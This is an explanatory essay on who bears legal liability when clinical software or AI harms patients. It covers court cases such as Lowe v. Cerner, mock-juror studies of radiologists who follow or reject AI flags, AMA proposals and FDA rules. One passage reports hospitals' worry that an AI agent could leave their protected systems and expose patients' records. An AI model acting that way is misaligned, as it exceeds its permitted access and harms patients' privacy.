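Vendors took their main legal argument from the law on drugs and medical devices. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who then decides for the patient. Ridgely and Greenberg thought it reasonable to assume that makers of decision support would get similar protection, though they cited no court that had granted it. Koppel (2019), in *Uses of the Legal System That Attenuate Patient Safety*, recalls that vendors' representatives at congressional and other hearings always began by describing their products as tools for learned intermediaries.

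Many contracts went further with a hold-harmless clause, under which the customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for harm from its software. Koppel and David Kreda drew attention to these clauses in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2009. In Koppel's account, the clause protects a vendor even when customers have repeatedly reported the fault that caused the harm. An American Medical Informatics Association task force and two Institute of Medicine reports urged vendors to drop the clause. Some vendors told Koppel they had, but as of 2019 he knew of none that had certified this. Contracts are hard to check because vendors treat them as confidential. One that Koppel obtained, between Epic and a Dallas hospital, was more than 3,000 pages long.

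Non-disclosure clauses also kept users from publicizing dangerous designs. According to Koppel, Wachter spent months getting permission to publish the ordering screen from the Septra case. Koppel also worked on an FDA-commissioned study of medication ordering screens. The researchers found more than 50 dangers, including drop-down items that users could not see and a system that failed to transmit orders to stop a drug. Vendors at first refused to let them record the screens, though all but one eventually agreed to publication.

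Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a developer that wants its software certified may not stop users from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experiences with it. The 2020 federal rule that implemented this also protects the sharing of screenshots, with some limits. Clinicians can now show one another a dangerous screen, but the Act did not ban hold-harmless clauses, so their hospital may still have agreed not to hold the vendor liable for any harm the screen causes.

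Federal regulators also relied on the clinician. A 1989 FDA draft policy exempted software that involved "competent human intervention" before it could affect a patient's health. The agency never formally adopted the draft, and by 1996 it had doubts, noting that increasingly complex software made it hard for practitioners to know when significant errors had occurred. An industry consortium responded that the FDA should regulate only high-risk software whose advice users could not easily recognize as wrong and override. Koppel considers the resulting lack of regulation a case of industry capture. But the Institute of Medicine, which was not a vendor, also recommended in 2011 that the FDA hold off on regulation, partly out of concern for innovation.

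Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. Clinicians have information about the patient that the software lacks, and they can reject its advice. Hospitals configure the software, train the staff and decide which alerts to use, and a vendor cannot supervise any of this from a distance. If vendors had to pay for every mistake their customers made, they might charge more or sell fewer useful products. These arguments are strong when a hospital chooses a bad setting or a doctor ignores a clear warning, but weak when the fault is in something the customer cannot see or change.

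Hospitals had less protection. Courts have held that hospitals are responsible for their employees' negligence and also owe patients duties of their own, such as maintaining safe equipment and enforcing adequate policies. Ridgely and Greenberg note that if a hospital modifies the software, even in seemingly trivial ways, the changes could help the vendor escape or reduce liability.

### *Lowe v. Cerner*

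The Fourth Circuit tested the vendors' arguments in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). In April 2016, 25-year-old Michael Taylor had his gallbladder removed at a Virginia hospital. Because he had sleep apnea, his surgeon, Dr. Booth, wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously, with an alarm if it fell. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. and chose "daily" and "once" from drop-down menus.

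Choosing "once" set the start time to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy's schedule. But the ordering screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and Cerner had built the software so that the hospital could not change that display. The correct time appeared only on a second screen, at the bottom of a list of 30 orders that took a lot of scrolling to read. The surgeon signed all 30 at once, as the software allowed. At about 10:30 the next morning, she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered permanent brain damage.

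The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, then sued Cerner for $50 million. A federal trial court granted Cerner summary judgment, ruling for the company without a trial. Yeary (2020), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, emphasized that the software was a framework that the hospital had configured and used for six years before the injury.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, vacated that ruling 2–1 and sent the case back for trial. It held that a jury could find two design defects, the misleading start time and the ability to approve orders without viewing them, but it did not itself find Cerner liable. Federal certification of the software as having a "safety-enhanced design" did not rule out a defect, because Lowe's experts relied on separate industry standards, including a usability protocol from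 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The judges also ruled that Lowe did not have to rule out every other cause. Under Virginia law an injury can have several causes, and Cerner could avoid liability on this ground only by proving that someone else's negligence had entirely replaced its own as the cause. The court cited a 2009 complaint from another hospital as relevant to the duty to warn. Cerner's software had delayed a patient's medication there until the next day, and Cerner had responded by displaying the start time at that hospital in a brighter color. The learned intermediary doctrine would probably not have helped Cerner much, since it protects a maker that has warned the clinician, and the surgeon said she had not known of the problem.

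Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought Lowe had sued Cerner because it had money. The hospital's staff had used the software for six years without such an accident. They had also missed the anesthesiologist's separate order for the same monitoring and failed to check Taylor's vital signs on schedule. Wilkinson feared that a sympathetic jury would punish the vendor for other people's mistakes and discourage technology that makes patients safer. The nursing failures matter because the staff might not have followed a correct order either, but they don't explain why the screen showed the wrong time.

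The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts in the circuit, and one of Lowe's experts was Ross Koppel, a longtime critic of vendors' contracts. Other plaintiffs could still use the same method. The NIST protocol used in the case also identifies alert fatigue as a usability problem, as Daniel noted a decade earlier. A plaintiff could cite it to argue that too many alerts are a design defect, a possibility Ridgely and Greenberg had raised.

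### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The software company did better, at least on negligence, in the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (2023). Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart screening in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software classified each result as "normal" or "abnormal" and reported his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition from his father's.

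Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, as well as the clinic and its two doctors. The court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise. The company's license left decisions about patient care to the clinic, and the failures she alleged, such as misreading scans and not referring her husband to a cardiologist, were the doctors' responsibility. The court said HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols, but the widow had neither alleged nor shown a mistake in either. Her cardiology expert declined to criticize HeartWise and instead blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program meant for people in their fifties.

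The "normal" result was misleading, but nobody showed that the software had misclassified the measurements it received. The ultrasound covered only part of the heart, and one of the doctors testified that no one had interpreted the images before Sampson died.

HeartWise still faced a fraud claim over its advertising. Its contract and lawyers described a limited screening tool, but Sampson's widow alleged that the company had promised on its website to detect serious health risks. The court allowed the claim to continue because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the website. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, but only because those defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims. The ruling therefore does not establish that doctors must question a "normal" result from software.

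### Few decisions and hard-to-prove defects

Both cases appear in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), for which Mello and Guha looked through 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups: faulty care-management software, clinicians' use of software in making decisions, and malfunctions in devices. In one device case, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine, and the plaintiffs sued the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

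*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, calls the signals from case law "somewhat faint." Judicial decisions also leave out most settlements. The only payment mentioned in the *Lowe* opinion came from a settlement with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, so a count of rulings against defendants would miss it.

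Whether software counts as a "product" remains uncertain. Ridgely and Greenberg wrote in 2012 that no court had applied product liability standards to computer software. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* reports that most decisions still suggest intangible information is not a product, but that *Lowe* leaves the question open.

Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect. Plaintiffs have to show how and why the error occurred, not just that the output was wrong. Most states also require them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Lowe's experts could point to software that changed a start time but left the old one on the screen, and the obvious alternative was to display the actual start time. Sampson's widow could not point to a comparable flaw.

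A patient injured by a machine-learning model may be in a similar position, since the error may come from millions of numerical settings that nobody can interpret. The patient could propose better training data, but would have to show that it would have prevented the error. Suing the doctor is also difficult, because a model can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that the doctor should have known its output was unreliable for this patient. Mello and Guha found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from traditional software, so rulings about an ordering screen could govern cases about a diagnostic model.

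## Who bears liability when clinicians follow or reject AI advice

Radiologists already use AI widely, and a finding they miss can kill a patient, so radiology is a likely place for these disputes to reach a jury. Suppose a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden stroke symptoms. The drug t-PA may dissolve a clot blocking an artery in the brain, but it can make a brain bleed much worse. A CT scan should show which the patient has. This patient has a bleed, an AI tool analyzes the scan, and a radiologist follows or rejects its answer.

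| AI's answer | Radiologist | What happens to the patient | Who could be sued, and why | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (flags the bleed) | Follows | Doctors withhold t-PA and treat the bleed | Probably nobody | A flag and a matching report |
| Right (flags the bleed) | Rejects | t-PA worsens the bleed | The radiologist for negligence; the hospital as employer | A correct warning that the radiologist dismissed |
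| Wrong (finds nothing) | Follows | t-PA worsens the bleed | The radiologist for negligence; the hospital as employer, or for choosing or monitoring the tool badly; the vendor for a defective design or a failure to warn | A clear result and a matching report |
| Wrong (finds nothing) | Rejects | Doctors withhold t-PA and treat the bleed | Probably nobody | An AI error that the radiologist caught |

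A radiologist who rejects a correct flag is in the worst legal position. Because the vendor's product worked, the patient has little case against the vendor, except to argue that constant false flags had taught radiologists to ignore the product. A jury could also see the scan with the bleed already marked, since some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

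*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors struggle to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. The usual defence is that the abnormality looks obvious only in hindsight. That defence is much weaker if an AI flagged the abnormality before the patient was treated.

When an AI misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient has more possible defendants but a harder case against some of them. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble proving a defect, much as Mello and Guha found in earlier software cases. He also expects the defendants to blame one another.

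*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) argues that patients should also be able to sue under informed consent if doctors don't tell them that AI played a meaningful part in a diagnosis. Even if courts agreed, a patient with a brain bleed would usually have to show that disclosure would have changed the decision about care, which is unlikely when the patient needed an emergency scan.

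The AI could also flag a bleed that isn't there. If the radiologist accepts that finding, a patient with a clot goes without t-PA and may be permanently disabled. The log would record that the radiologist and the AI agreed, and the patient might never learn of the error.

### How mock jurors judged the radiologist

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested cases like these on members of the public and published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version left out AI. In the others, an AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants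 also learned the AI's error rate.

In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found it, 72.9% did, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Rejecting a correct AI therefore raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI, while agreeing with a mistaken one lowered it by only about six. In the chest case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

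Bernstein thinks people may treat AI as magic. That may be part of the explanation, but some penalty for rejecting a correct flag is reasonable, because the flag shows that the bleed was detectable and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the flags are false. Rejecting a flag may be sensible if nine in ten are false, but it looks careless if only one in ten is. Jurors need the error rate to tell these situations apart, and those who received it were more lenient toward the radiologist.

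When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors its false omission rate (the share of its "clear" results that are wrong) cut support for the patient from a half to a third. This result is harder to explain, because the more often an AI misses bleeds, the weaker its miss is as evidence that this one was hard to see. Perhaps the rate made jurors see mistakes as normal, which would help defendants but wouldn't be a careful weighing of the evidence.

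*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, tested whether the radiologist's routine affected liability judgments. It presented 282 people with the brain-bleed case, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. About 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

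That is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so a first reading without the AI may remove most of the penalty. The comparison is loose because they were separate experiments, and the follow-up can't show whether jurors cared about the second look or about the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The radiologist in the scenario was wrong both times, so the second reading didn't help the patient. Double reading also takes time, and the first opinion wouldn't be much use in court unless the log recorded it.

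Clinicians' decisions are easier to defend when they go along with the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with the AI has become too legally risky, and that patients suffer needless scans and anxiety as a result. Electronic health record vendors had a similar incentive to add alerts.

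### Standard and nonstandard treatment

An AI may also recommend a treatment that departs from usual practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a patient with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the physician accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7, and a higher rating implied less risk of liability.

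| AI recommended | Physician | Dose given | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The 2023 ratings come from *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), in which Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans.

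These averages roughly separate the effect of accepting the AI's advice from the effect of giving the standard dose. In 2020, physicians scored about 1.2 points higher if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it, and about 0.7 points higher if they gave the standard dose than if they did not. In 2023, the gaps were only about 0.4 and 0.3 points, and the scores for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent.

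Jurors may prefer doctors who follow AI, but the size of that preference is uncertain. The two surveys are weak evidence that Americans became less impressed by AI, because their wording differed and the second lost nearly half its American participants to failed attention checks or unfinished surveys. The 248 German physicians in the later study showed a similar pattern, so the preference may not be confined to laypeople. This matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

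Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, sees more danger in following unusual advice. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), he argues that a physician who follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care can be in legal jeopardy. He and the mock jurors could both be right, because experts in a real trial testify about what a prudent physician would have done, and a persuasive expert could make a fivefold dose look indefensible. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no such testimony.

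Participants also did not deliberate, watch a cross-examination or hear the radiologist explain the decision, and they knew from the start that the patient had been harmed. The percentages therefore don't predict how often real patients would win, and the differences between versions of the vignette are more informative than the percentages themselves.

Most cases settle, but expected verdicts still influence settlement amounts. If a patient would receive $2 million by winning, and an AI flag raised the chance of winning from 56% to 73%, the expected award would rise from $1.12 million to $1.46 million. The flag could then add roughly $340,000 to a settlement, though the real change could be much smaller.

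### Few lawsuits so far

Anderson, whose company is the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the country, told KevinMD in June 2026 that he had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. That is useful evidence, but the scarcity may reflect timing more than safety. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports Berlin's figures on the delay between a new imaging technology and the first lawsuit over its use: more than ten years for ultrasound, eight for CT and four for MRI. Lawsuits may also be rare because patients can't sue over an AI they don't know about.

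Recent coverage cites an old lawsuit, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the Alabama heart-screening case. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. That may be true of AI in general, but there are too few medical rulings to show that it holds in medicine, and *Sampson* is evidence against it on negligence.

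In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers are currently liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using.

### Contracts, caps and logs

A contract can change who ultimately pays. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's losses from a claim, which goes further than the hold-harmless clauses in older EHR contracts. Suppose a jury awards a patient $5 million and assigns $3 million to the AI vendor and $2 million to the hospital. If the hospital has indemnified the vendor for such claims, the hospital pays the full $5 million.

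An indemnity can also protect the hospital, but a cap may make it nearly worthless. If the vendor covers the hospital's losses only up to one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital still pays $1.8 million of its $2 million share.

Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, is targeting vendors' indemnification clauses. Brian Anderson describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals worry, among other things, that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

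In a contract with an AI vendor, access to logs deserves as much attention as money. The hospital's own system may record that the AI flagged a scan, while the vendor holds the records of the model's version, the data it received and its confidence score. The model may also have changed several times before trial. Unless the contract requires the vendor to keep these records and hand them over, a radiologist may be unable to show that the tool was unreliable, or a patient that it was defective. The Cures Act's ban on gag clauses helps little because it doesn't give users data they never had. The ban also depends on federal certification, which many AI tools may not need.

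Clinicians can at least improve the part of the record they write. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* suggests that a lawyer may ask whether the clinician considered the AI's input, whether and why they overrode it, and whether they documented their reasoning. A sentence explaining why a flag looked false would probably help. If false flags are frequent, though, writing that sentence every time becomes the kind of chore that produced alert fatigue.

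### The AMA's proposals and the replies

The AMA released a liability framework in October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities, and that the AMA argues physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control. According to Tanner, the framework's principle is that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

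In November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Organizations that require clinicians to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors, and AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The case for this is strongest when the physician has no real chance to catch the error. Bettelheim suggests that a triage system might misjudge how sick a patient is without the attending doctor's knowledge, or an AI might base a plausible recommendation on an outdated diagnosis that the physician can't check. Juries may blame the physician anyway. Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins researchers, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors,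 health systems or regulators, because a human operator appears to be in control.

The case for a liability shield is weaker for the missed brain bleed, because the radiologist has the scan and is responsible for examining it. Shielding a radiologist who agreed with the AI's miss would give radiologists less reason to look carefully, and experiments already suggest that clinicians tend to check too little.

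The proposal also seems not to protect the radiologist whom mock jurors treated most harshly. If the AI correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist rejects the finding, the AI product hasn't injured anyone, so a shield against liability for harm from AI products presumably wouldn't apply. The law would then protect doctors who follow wrong advice but not those who reject correct advice, which would add to the existing pressure to agree with the AI. That might be acceptable if the tool is very accurate, but not if it is mediocre.

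Patients could lose as well, because they would have to rely on a claim against the developer, which is often harder to prove. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the developer could pay, but the patient would still have to prove the claim. A shield makes much more sense if the law also makes it easier to claim against the developer, for example by requiring it to disclose error rates and logs.

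The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, as do its opponents. In comments on federal AI policy, the AMA has said that liability concerns make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. The experiments by Tobia and Tacconelli suggest that jurors may favor physicians who adopt it, though fear of a lawsuit could deter physicians even if that fear is exaggerated.

Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, because opaque models make flaws difficult for anyone else to find. That is fair, but hospitals choose the tools and see local results that a vendor may not. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. It has a point about low-risk products. But for a tool that looks for brain bleeds, a radiologist,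 a hospital or a jury would need performance data from real hospitals to judge whether rejecting a flag was reasonable.

### What the FDA requires of human review

Federal law still relies heavily on the clinician. The Cures Act exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it advises a health care professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but it cannot remove this condition because it is in the statute.

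The condition requires the software to make review possible. It doesn't require the clinician to carry out the review, or the hospital to allow time for it. A tool that provides a full explanation of its advice could therefore meet the condition even if a doctor accepts the advice in two seconds.

The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so the brain-bleed tool counts as a device. Most imaging AI reaches the market through a lighter review than the full approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, and after that lighter review, injured patients can generally still sue the maker under state law. If more of these tools went through full approval, the AMA's shield could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but the agency's authority would still cover only devices, not all health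 care AI.

### When no clinician decides

So far, every defendant could point to a clinician who made the final decision. That defense becomes difficult when AI deals with the patient directly. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals as part of Utah's experiment with AI care, has obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic's policy might be a sign that technology companies are starting to accept some of it. One company's insurance is weak evidence of a trend, but a malpractice policy is hard to reconcile with the argument EHR vendors made for years that they did not practice medicine.

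Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since a doctor first prescribed a drug, and an AI renews it at the old dose without anyone reviewing the decision. The AI company couldn't easily use the learned intermediary doctrine, because no clinician received its warning and then decided for the patient. A license like HeartWise's, which left medical decisions to the clinic, wouldn't help the company much either. The original doctor might still be a defendant, but could argue that the prescription was safe when written and that they didn't renew it.

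A court would then have to choose between asking whether the AI did what a reasonably prudent clinician would have done, as in a malpractice case, and asking whether the product had a defect. The first test would probably be easier for the patient, who could show that any competent doctor would have checked the kidneys. The patient would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. Renewals are also a fairly easy first case, because a human originally chose the drug. If an AI made the diagnosis and picked the drug, there would be no earlier prescriber to blame.

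Most chatbots don't go this far. *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (Pacifici, 2026) quotes a June 2026 Washington Post report that chatbots could legally offer medical guidance only with a disclaimer, although the Trump administration was laying the groundwork for ones that diagnose and prescribe. A disclaimer tells patients to see a doctor, but no doctor takes part in the conversation. Even so, MDLinx warns that if a chatbot's reassurance leads a patient to delay care, a doctor who later misses the warning signs could also face scrutiny.
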